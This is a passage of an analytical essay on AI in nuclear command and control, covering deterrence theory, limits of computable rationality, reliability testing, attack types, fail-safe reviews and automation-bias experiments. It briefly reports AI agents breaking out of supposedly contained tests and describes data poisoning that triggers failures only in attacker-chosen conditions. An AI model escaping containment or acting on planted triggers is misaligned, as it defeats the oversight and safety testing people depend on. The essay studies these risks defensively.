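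Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour used game theory to reach conclusions much closer to Amadae's preferences. In *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), they criticised the older theory for assuming that war is always every state's worst outcome. If it were, no threat to fight would be credible. In their models, some states would rather fight than give in and others would not, and neither side can be certain which kind it faces. Deterrence works when a potential attacker thinks the defender is likely enough to fight.

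Beyond a certain point, making war more destructive adds little to deterrence. If an attacker hopes to gain 10, doubling its possible loss from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the chance of retaliation needed for deterrence from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The change matters only if the attacker's estimate of that chance falls between those two numbers. Zagare therefore argued for a small deterrent force and against large margins of overkill.

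Amadae objects in a note that Zagare and Kilgour's case assumes the preferences of an aggressor. A theory of deterrence seems to require this assumption, because a state that preferred peace to victory would not need deterring unless it feared being attacked.

War-fighting plans can also be explained without theories of reason. Amadae lists two such explanations, politicians' wish to look strong and the interests of the nuclear weapons industry, though she considers deterrence theory "at least equally complicit". She also notes that the United States originally refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first because it wanted to deter a Soviet land invasion of Europe. The refusal outlasted that danger, which she takes as a sign that the theory now sustains it. But the United States still has allies who rely on its nuclear weapons, and some might object if it ruled out first use. The armed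 services had interests too. For example, the high damage requirements in the first joint war plan justified buying more weapons.

Comparing countries weakens the case for game theory as the main cause. Soviet military doctrine, which did not come from RAND, stressed the advantage of striking first. British officials could read the same American theorists, yet Britain now keeps its nuclear weapons only on submarines, which are best suited to retaliation. Cost and geography probably explain more of this difference than any view of rationality.

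### People and computers in the command system

The last step of Amadae's argument fits Blair's account of people in the launch system as "virtual automatons". She also cites a 1981 symposium talk by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, which she describes as a frank discussion of relying on AI to preserve the chain of command when people and communications had been lost.

However, strict procedures such as code checks and the two-person rule also exist to stop a single officer from acting on private judgment, and the reason for this is clear without game theory.

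In 2018 Amadae expected algorithms to assist with a decision to start a nuclear war, if not carry it out. Strategic Command's work on decision-support tools bears out the first part of that prediction, but there is little evidence for the second. Shanahan sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that no political leader would give up the most important decision of their life, or blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. This argument is convincing about a formal handover of power, but less reassuring about a leader who decides freely among options that software has selected.

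Horowitz (2026) explains risky automation by states' confidence in their second-strike forces, without any theory of reason. He expects states that lack this confidence to be more likely than confident states to use AI in dangerous ways. The history of Perimeter fits his explanation better than Amadae's. If computable rationality were the main cause, the United States, where the theory was strongest, should have been the first to automate retaliation. But the Soviet Union did so first, because it feared losing its leaders in a first strike.

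### What a machine can and cannot compute

Amadae's argument also depends on the mathematical claim that a machine could make the choices that count as rational in game theory. Amadae's *Computation of Rational Action* defends this claim even for strategies that involve chance.

For example, suppose a patrol can guard only one of two depots each night. A raider would gain 3 from the first depot or 1 from the second, but nothing from a guarded one. The patrol does best by guarding the first depot three-quarters of the time. The raider's expected gain is then 0.75 at either depot. A program would calculate the same three-quarters every time, then use a random number to choose each night's depot, so the patrol's movements would vary even though the procedure is fixed.

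For any game with a finite number of moves and options, a program could in principle find a best strategy by checking all the possibilities. This is not true of every game. In 1957 the mathematician Michael Rabin described one that the second player can always win, although no program can be certain of winning it. It uses a computer program that prints an endless list of whole numbers, and it has three moves:

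1. The first player names a number, i.
2. The second player names a number, j.
3. The first player names a position on the list. If the number at that position is i + j, the first player wins. Otherwise the second player wins.

The second player wins by choosing j so that i + j never appears on the list. Infinitely many numbers never appear, so such a j always exists. If a program could always find one, running it on larger and larger values of i would produce infinitely many missing numbers. Rabin used a kind of list, devised by the logician Emil Post, for which no program can do this. Any program playing second can therefore be beaten by a first player who makes the right moves.

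The forum post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* gives a shorter argument for a similar limit. A perfectly rational agent always chooses what is best for it, so if it is offered a reward for saying correctly whether a given program will ever stop running, it will always answer correctly. But Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly in every case, so no program can be a perfectly rational agent in this sense.

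Binmore, whose machine player Amadae quotes, also found that no such machine can predict the choices of every rival machine. Suppose engineers build a program that reads any rival program's code and predicts whether the rival will attack or wait. Someone else can then write a rival that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what is predicted. The predictor will either be wrong about this rival or never finish. It may still work well against many other rivals, such as one that always waits.

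Other choices are computable but may take too long. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomize. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, as with the raider and the patrol, linear programming can find an equilibrium efficiently. Nuclear war is different because both sides can lose. In 2006 two groups of computer scientists, one including Constantinos Daskalakis and the other Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, showed that finding an equilibrium in general belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method that always works, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

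If each side has 30 possible actions, as in Payne's tournament, a program that tried every combination of actions the two sides might mix would have to check about a billion billion cases for a single turn. Better methods usually solve a game of that size quickly, though the time they need in the worst case also grows very fast as games get larger. Over 20 turns, there are about 10⁵⁹ possible sequences of play, so a program could only approximate a solution.

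A machine marketed as playing a nuclear crisis "optimally" would therefore be optimal only for a simplified model with payoffs that its designers chose. Even a perfect solution to that model might not determine what the machine should do, because many games have several equilibria. Chicken has one equilibrium in which the first player backs down and another in which the second does. Two machines could each play their part in the equilibrium where the other backs down, so that both go ahead and produce the worst outcome for both.

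These results do not show that people would do better. A president choosing from a book of options has a finite list of moves, so Rabin's theorem is no obstacle to a program in that position. There is also no evidence that humans can solve problems that no program can. Programs can play very well without finding perfect strategies, as they have against leading poker professionals. The results do count against claims that a machine or an idealised human player is guaranteed to be rational.

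The nuclear benchmark results also separate computation from rational choice, which Amadae joins together. A language model is a computable procedure, but the models tested often gave different recommendations when researchers asked the same question again. That kind of inconsistency violates rational choice theory. A machine can therefore make choices without understanding them or being rational in the game theorist's sense.

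### Whether understanding matters to a launch decision

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, defends human judgment in "Salvific User Error", published in the International Institute for Strategic Studies journal *Survival* (68.2, April-May 2026). According to the Russian-language outlet RTVI, he argues that purely rational deterrence leads to disaster, and that doubt, fear and caution, which look like human flaws, give leaders a reason to stop and reassess. Orlando would use AI for intelligence, data analysis and making systems more reliable, but would not let it decide to launch. He thinks it handles unfamiliar situations badly because it does not understand cause and effect.

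Some of his evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He repeats the story that the Greenland radar reported a 99.9 percent certainty of attack in 1960, but the official histories do not support it. He also says that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, which nobody can know. And he cites CAPTCHA puzzles as proof that a small departure from routine can defeat AI, although by 2024 researchers had built programs that solve common versions.

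Human involvement has also failed to prevent mistakes, and a leader who understands the stakes may still misjudge them. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could amplify people's cognitive blind spots and overwhelm them with information.

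The best reply to Orlando is that the hesitation he values could tempt an enemy to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the irrationality of carrying out a nuclear threat would not stop a computer unless its programmers made it take that into account. In their experiments, automated threats made British MPs somewhat more willing to back down. Orlando accepts part of this. He doubts that anyone could guarantee compliance with a ban on automated launch, and he thinks an attacker who suspects that retaliation is automatic may be less likely to strike. He compares this to the "madman theory", in which a leader benefits from seeming irrational enough to carry out a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz nevertheless advise NATO countries not to automate.

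How much deterrence a state loses through human hesitation depends on how well its forces would survive a first strike. Suppose hesitation halves the chance of retaliation, from 60 to 30 percent. In the earlier deterrence example, a 1 percent chance of devastating retaliation was enough to deter an attacker, so the attacker would still be deterred. When a first strike could destroy most of the victim's weapons, deterrence required a 33 percent chance of retaliation, so hesitation would make the attack worthwhile. A state with secure submarines can therefore leave the decision to people who might refuse without losing the deterrence that a state with vulnerable forces would lose.

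Engineers could program a machine to wait, or to require confirmation from another kind of sensor, even if it did not understand the situation. A person who does understand it can also notice a reason for doubt that nobody listed in advance, as Petrov did when he thought five missiles were too few for a real first strike. Programmers could turn his reason into a rule afterwards, but an enemy who learned the rule could fire only five missiles to make a real attack look like a false alarm.

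The same reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when false data showed an all-out attack. Officers found the error by checking the display against working sensors, a comparison simple enough for a program to make.

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, proposes that language models help the military understand how a conflict might escalate while people keep control of launch decisions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the research institute RUSI, also describes AI's main effect as changing how people think about escalation and risk. ChinaTalk's interview with former officials raised the harder question of what to do if AI outperforms people at a task where governments have insisted on a human in the loop. For launch decisions, it would be hard to tell whether AI had outperformed people, because there have been no real nuclear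 missile attacks on which to test either.

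## Showing that a system is reliable enough

Even a perfect simulation of a nuclear attack would not make testing easy, because the worst failures have to be so rare. In the earlier comparison of prevented attacks with mistaken launches, an automated retaliation system did more good than harm only if it launched by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. A system with ten times that rate of mistaken launches would still have a 95 percent chance of getting through its first decade without one, so ten years without a mistaken launch would be almost no evidence that a system met the standard.

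### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean record would be less than 5 percent likely, so testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that

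p < 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a hundred trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. To support a rate below one mistaken launch in 2,000 years, testers need about 6,000 system-years without a mistaken launch. If one occurs during the tests, they need about 9,500 system-years in total.

Running a thousand copies of the system for six years would provide little more evidence than running one if they all received the same data, because they would make the same mistakes. Each copy would need its own history of sensor readings, equipment faults and political crises, and most of that would have to come from simulations. A system switched on only in a crisis would have an easier standard to meet. Under the earlier assumptions, its chance of a mistaken launch could be as high as 1 in 200 per crisis, but showing that it met this standard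 would still take 600 realistic crises without a failure.

The trials also have to resemble actual use. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked reliably on the Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew a different path and reached a horizontal speed too high for one part of the program to handle. The backup computer ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

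The rule of three also limits what we can conclude from the history of deterrence. About 80 years without a nuclear war support only the conclusion that the yearly risk is below about 4 percent, and even that assumes the risk never changed. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has studied the risk of nuclear war, calculates that at 1 percent a year, a child born today would have less than an even chance of living 85 years without a nuclear war. He would accept a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, which is about the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike. The historical record is compatible with both levels of risk. Because the range is so wide, Hellman thinks even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred would be useful.

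To get such an estimate, analysts can split a rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiply their probabilities. If each of the five best-known false alarms since 1960 had a 1 percent chance of ending in a nuclear launch, the average would be about one launch in 1,300 years. If the chance was 0.1 percent, it would be one in 13,000 years. Records show how often alarms occur, but no alarm has ever led to a launch, so the result depends mostly on a guess about how likely an alarm is to lead to one.

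Operators of civilian reactors have more experience to check such calculations against, but they can still be badly wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a backup system that was calculated to be highly reliable but was much less reliable in practice. It also criticises American regulators for using incomplete risk studies to justify fewer tests and inspections of safety equipment. Reducing tests also makes it less likely that anyone will discover errors in the studies.

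### Normal accidents and high reliability

Testing cannot settle whether a system is reliable enough, so much depends on how well organisations handle dangerous technology. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, with little time or slack for anyone to stop the process or improvise.

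A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely spreads before someone notices. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they come from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

High-reliability theory came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, which had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to imply. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, and a culture in which junior staff could stop an operation they thought unsafe.

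Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow. One of his examples shows how an added safeguard can create a common-cause failure. In the 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept a nuclear-armed B-52 circling near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the base was under attack or a communications line had failed. In January 1968 the bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed onto the sea ice a few miles from the base. Its bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the base and one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together and sensors at Thule would have reported the explosion, which could have created a very convincing false alarm of an attack.

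Members of the two schools can interpret the same near misses in opposite ways. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* notes that documents and testimony have revealed many points at which the Cuban missile crisis could have escalated to nuclear war, some because of incomplete information and others because subordinates acted inappropriately. A high-reliability theorist can point out that none of these led to war, so some of the checks must have worked, while a follower of Perrow can answer that the checks were needed alarmingly often. In the calculation above, the optimist chooses 0.1 percent or less for the last step and the pessimist 1 percent or more.

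High-reliability theory is most convincing about work that people do every day. Carrier crews land aircraft thousands of times a year and learn from small mistakes. Missile crews and warning officers also practise constantly, but they have never had a real attack to learn from. Routine work in the nuclear forces has not always met the theory's standards. In 2014 the Pentagon conducted what the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Review To Fix Nuclear Problems* called "yet another review". It identified more than 100 management and personnel problems to fix, at a cost of several billion dollars over five years.

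Automation tends to tighten coupling. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that dead-hand systems, or systems that can rapidly retarget a whole missile arsenal, would make it easier for an accident to lead directly to catastrophe. Giving operators a short time to intervene may not help. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the operators in one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 had one minute to override the system but trusted it instead.

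Rival systems can also become coupled. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes the 2010 flash crash to a feedback loop in which trading programs amplified ordinary price movements. Two countries' warning and alert systems might similarly amplify each other. Neither country could test for this properly, because each keeps its own system secret.

### What machine learning adds

For some fixed-rule programs, such as one that checks launch codes, engineers can avoid the rule of three by proving mathematically that the program does what its specification requires for every possible input. The specification can still be wrong. A proof would not have helped with the 1960 moonrise, because the radar's designers had not thought of it.

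Such proofs are much less useful for machine learning, because engineers use it mainly for tasks that nobody can specify exactly. Testers therefore have to rely on trials. Chatham House adds that investigators may be unable to reproduce the decisions of neural networks, the programs behind most current machine learning. If they cannot reproduce a failure, they cannot be sure they have fixed it.

Updates also make reliability harder to show. Retraining a program to recognise a new missile may change how it responds to old ones, so the previous version's error-free trials are only weak evidence about the new version. If engineers stop updating the program, its test record remains valid, but the world gradually becomes less like its training data.

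A language model's explanations cannot make up for the missing trials. They can contain invented evidence, such as the non-existent legal precedents that Shaw and colleagues mention. Some of these weaknesses may be permanent. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that some risks are inherent in machine learning and recommends that governments limit their own use of it.

Civilian nuclear regulators have begun to work out what evidence would be adequate. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes an exercise in which regulators, operators and developers prepared a mock safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The exercise concerned AI that monitors a power plant in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).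 Participants concluded that the data had to be representative and well governed, not just plentiful. They also recommended work on standards for verifying AI, which the industry still lacks. A working power plant produces data every second, but there is almost no data from real nuclear attacks, so a similar case for attack warning would be much harder to make.

### Deliberate attack

The rule of three holds only if failures happen by chance, but an attacker looks for the conditions that make a system fail and then creates them. A flaw that random testing would expose once in a billion trials could therefore cause a failure the first time an enemy tried to exploit it.

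The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that AI gives attackers more ways into the nuclear command system. The main types of attack affect different parts of the system.

| Type of attack | What the attacker changes | Why ordinary tests may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data | The examples from which a program learns | The program may behave normally except in circumstances the attacker chose |
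| Deceptive inputs | What a working program receives | Testers mostly try inputs they expect to see |
| Network intrusion | Messages in transit, or whether they arrive | Every component may pass its own test |
| Supply chain | Parts or software before delivery | The buyer may have no untampered version for comparison |

Any of these could undermine either half of the always/never requirement, by creating a false warning or blocking a real order. Shaw and colleagues illustrate supply-chain attacks with the 2024 operation in which pagers and walkie-talkies used by Hezbollah exploded. The attackers had hidden explosives in these ordinary consumer products, and the owners carried them without noticing.

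AI also helps attackers. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) notes that in September 2026 Anthropic published evidence that states and other groups had tried to use advanced AI for cyber operations. The same month, OpenAI rated one of its models "critical" for cyber capability for the first time. A security test from a few years ago is now weaker evidence because the testers were imitating less capable attackers, though neither announcement shows that anyone has broken into a nuclear command system.

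### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit organisation, wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts examine the whole nuclear weapons system for ways someone might use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, a state can hold such a review without negotiating with anyone.

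The model is an American review led in the early 1990s by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits the review with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds compelling evidence for one of them, the addition of coded locks to missile submarines, which the Navy apparently completed in 1996 or 1997. The reviewers also considered devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, but the public record does not show what they recommended or whether the military acted on it.

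A review of this kind can find a missing lock, an unclear procedure or a gap between two organisations' responsibilities, but it cannot measure a failure rate of one in 2,000 years. It also describes the system only at the time of the review, and about thirty years passed between the Kirkpatrick review and the next one, which Congress ordered in the defence act for 2022. The new reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. Large parts of the Kirkpatrick report are still secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the military fixed every problem it described.

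Isabelle Williams of NTI argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that experts can adequately test them. She wants new reviews that account for AI. To keep up with software, these would have to take place either after major updates or much more often than every thirty years.

### A risk-assessment framework

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard assessment for each use of AI in nuclear command or in maintaining warheads. The Pentagon's nuclear policy offices, Strategic Command, the military research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, would write it together. The Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it with Strategic Command. Assessors would test for three kinds of problem:

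- *Invented content.* They would measure how often a model states falsehoods confidently, using data like those it would handle in service, some of them secret.
- *Overreliance.* They would observe operators using the system in conditions close to real ones, including when tired, distracted or under pressure.
- *Weak security.* They would simulate known types of attack and see how both the system and its operators respond.

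These tests would catch frequent errors, and probably many that appear only when people and software work together. But the proposal does not set a pass mark, and no practical number of tests could establish the low error rates that a launch system requires. Testing against known attacks would also miss new ones. Strategic Command would help judge tools it wants to use, so an independent assessor would make the results more believable.

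Several programs might also be approved separately under the framework without tests of how they interact. In *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, a study for the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022) criticise earlier research for examining one technology at a time. They recommend nuclear exercises that rely more heavily on new technology, and regular assessments of its resilience. They also note that some technologies may be unavailable late in a conflict, so exercises should include cases in which tools that officers depend on stop working.

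Assessors might themselves rely on AI. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that a reviewer who routinely sees a program's output before forming a view may treat the lack of a flagged problem as evidence that nothing is wrong. The program may have been unable to detect the problem. Assessors can reduce this risk by recording their own judgment before they see the output.

### Isolation and diverse redundancy

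The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a 2026 roundtable where participants discussed running some AI tools on computers not connected to outside networks. Designers could also keep critical functions, such as checking launch codes, in small fixed-rule programs that no AI tool can alter.

Isolation would block many remote attacks and stop a faulty planning tool from sending orders. It would not remove tampering done before delivery or correct false information that arrives through an approved channel. A warning system cannot be fully isolated, because it needs data from sensors around the world. Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be contained.

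Redundancy means having more than one component do the same job. The Ariane 5 failure showed why identical copies are not enough for software. Diverse redundancy compares the answers of programs that different teams have built by different methods. Suppose each program falsely reports an attack in 1 percent of trials and misses 1 percent of real attacks. In the third column, a tenth of the false reports come from a fault that all the programs share.

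| Rule for accepting a report of attack | False reports, no shared faults | False reports, some shared faults | Missed attacks, no shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program alone | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 2% | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 0.11% | 2% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3% |

Requiring agreement makes false reports rarer but can cause the system to miss more real attacks. Requiring two out of three to agree is a good compromise, which is why engineers often use it. But as with warning sensors, no voting rule can reduce false reports below the 0.1 percent that come from the shared fault.

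Programs written by separate teams can still share faults. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because programmers tend to find the same problems difficult. Language models from competing companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may also share more errors than their separate development suggests. A fixed-rule program and a direct display of sensor data would probably be better checks on a language model than a second language model.

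### Starting with low-consequence tasks

The roundtable report also recommends beginning with uses such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance and finding weaknesses in computer security. The rule of three is practical for these tasks. If a maintenance program makes 300 correct predictions in a row, its error rate is probably below 1 percent. That may be good enough when a technician can inspect the part and a mistake wastes a few hours of work.

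Staged use would catch common faults while they can do little harm, and operators would learn how the software tends to fail. But staged use would miss faults that appear only in a crisis. A good record in one task is also weak evidence about a different one, since predicting when a pump will wear out has little in common with judging whether a missile is coming. The greater danger is that officers come to trust a program because it has been reliable at easy work. The report calls the gradual spread of a tool into more sensitive decisions "function creep" and recommends preventing it.

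A fixed rule could require new evidence before a program moved to a more serious task, counting only trials of that task. Programs that sort images or check equipment could meet this rule, but a program that launched weapons could not. Testing even the version used only in emergencies would require 600 realistic crises, which do not exist.

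## What human control requires in practice

Since no practical test could show that a launch program is reliable enough, governments rely on people to catch its mistakes. This works only if those people judge the program's output for themselves. A duty officer who sees a one-line assessment and has two minutes to respond can press "confirm" without knowing whether the assessment is true.

Approval can also become a habit. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion article in Military Times, describes a radiation-therapy machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages until the operator pressed P to proceed. The errors rarely meant anything, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or even hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly delivered repeated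 overdoses.

### What a real check needs

A person needs five things to check a machine's assessment properly:

- Independent information, meaning evidence that the program has not already filtered.
- Enough time to examine that evidence, which a missile attack might not allow.
- Knowledge of how the program tends to fail. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends certifying military AI before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know when a system is likely to fail.
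- Authority to refuse, with a clear rule about what happens next.
- No penalty for refusing or for asking questions. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

A formal requirement for human control does not guarantee meaningful control in practice. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that American air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control" for about twenty years, but nobody clearly defined the term. Developers and users said they met the requirement even when there was little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

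### Why a second opinion must be independent

Suppose a program and an officer review the same alarms, and each misjudges 10 percent of them. If their errors are independent, they both misjudge the same 1 percent of alarms. If the officer always follows the program, they both misjudge the same 10 percent, and the officer's review prevents none of the program's errors.

| How often the officer copies the program | Both wrong | They disagree |
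|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 18% |
| Half the time | 5.5% | 9% |
| Nine times in ten | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| Always | 10% | 0% |

As the officer copies the program more often, the two disagree less, so together they can look more reliable while becoming less reliable. A commander who saw them agree on 98 percent of alarms might be reassured, even though both would be wrong about 9 percent of them.

Independence also has a drawback, because someone has to decide what to do when the two reviewers disagree. If officers treat an alarm as an attack only when both reviewers judge it to be one, they will dismiss 19 percent of real attacks.

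### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice in a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then saw an adviser's answer and could keep or change their own. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, and whether they described it as extensively tested or still in training. They also chose at random whether its advice was right or wrong. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

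Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them more careful.

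But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since half of the advice was right. Participants had answered only 53 percent of the practice questions correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser. Among people who did badly in practice, those with more AI background were better at telling good advice from bad, with accuracy rising from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

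*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which people followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
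| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds in which people did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Its 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so the difference is probably real, but its cause is less clear. The cadets had military and AI training, but they also all attended an American academy, volunteered for the study, and took part three years after the public sample, which came from nine countries. The paper acknowledges that it cannot prove that training made the difference.

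The figures in the last row are probably too high. They appear to show that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, and Kahn and colleagues interpret them that way. Kahn and colleagues describe counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. That should be about half of the rounds with AI advice, since the choice was two-way and the advice was random. Their totals, 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, instead match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with someone who was already right. A participant who sensibly kept a correct answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

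Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, even though the "tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. Trusting a tested adviser more is usually sensible, but it could lead an officer to trust a program too much in a crisis that differed from the conditions in which engineers had tested it.

Both experiments may understate automation bias in real operations because participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. A warning officer would often see the computer's assessment first. The experiments also did not measure whether participants missed a threat when the machine gave no alert.

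The advisers in these experiments gave only a short identification, while a language model can provide a fluent argument. Erskine and Miller (2026) fear in *Computer says, “war”* that leaders will mistake this fluency for understanding and moral judgment, and so defer to the model and feel less responsible for the decision. Their argument is plausible, but they do not measure how much more often people defer to a fluent model than to a simpler program.

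### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can either wait for an operator to approve each shot or fire automatically unless someone stops it. Its manufacturer described it as automated with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, learned from one of its engineers that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when commanders would accept great risks. Patriot operated in crowded airspace, where its computer was more likely to misidentify an object.

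During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the first attack, in late March, killed both crew members of a British Tornado. The computer had classified the plane as a missile designed to attack radars, and the rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again. They put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire at once. The interceptor's radar found no ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor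 hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley disagreed, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer had the authority to stop the attack but lacked the time and a clear understanding of the system. The safeguard also added a step without giving anyone better information about the target.

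Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of the incidents a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified target while Patriot was in semi-automatic mode. This is hard to apply to the F-18, since Hawley describes an automatic launch, but it may describe the Tornado. If so, the Tornado was lost with a human in the loop and the F-18 with a human on the loop.

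Major General Michael Vane, who then headed Army air defence, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes his concern about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". The Army had encouraged that trust by reducing crews' training and experience after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, although Hawley had warned about the dangers of automatic mode in a 1992 paper.

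After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule prevented further mistakes, but Hawley thought it also made Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, because there was often too little time to get permission. Planners who add approvals to a nuclear launch under attack would face the same problem.

### When people reject correct information

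In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a climbing civilian airliner, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received an intelligence warning of a possible attack that weekend.

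The 2024 study describes the crew as failing to recognise the information, while Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as rejecting it. Both may have happened under such stress, but the difference matters for prevention because officers who distrust a correct display need different training from officers who misread it.

The Navy's AEGIS and the Army's Patriot have similar automatic functions, but the Navy preferred human decisions and the Army preferred the machine's. Both approaches led to the deaths of people the crews did not intend to attack. A rule that always favours the human, or always favours the machine, will therefore fail whenever the other is right.

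### Is a human in the loop enough?

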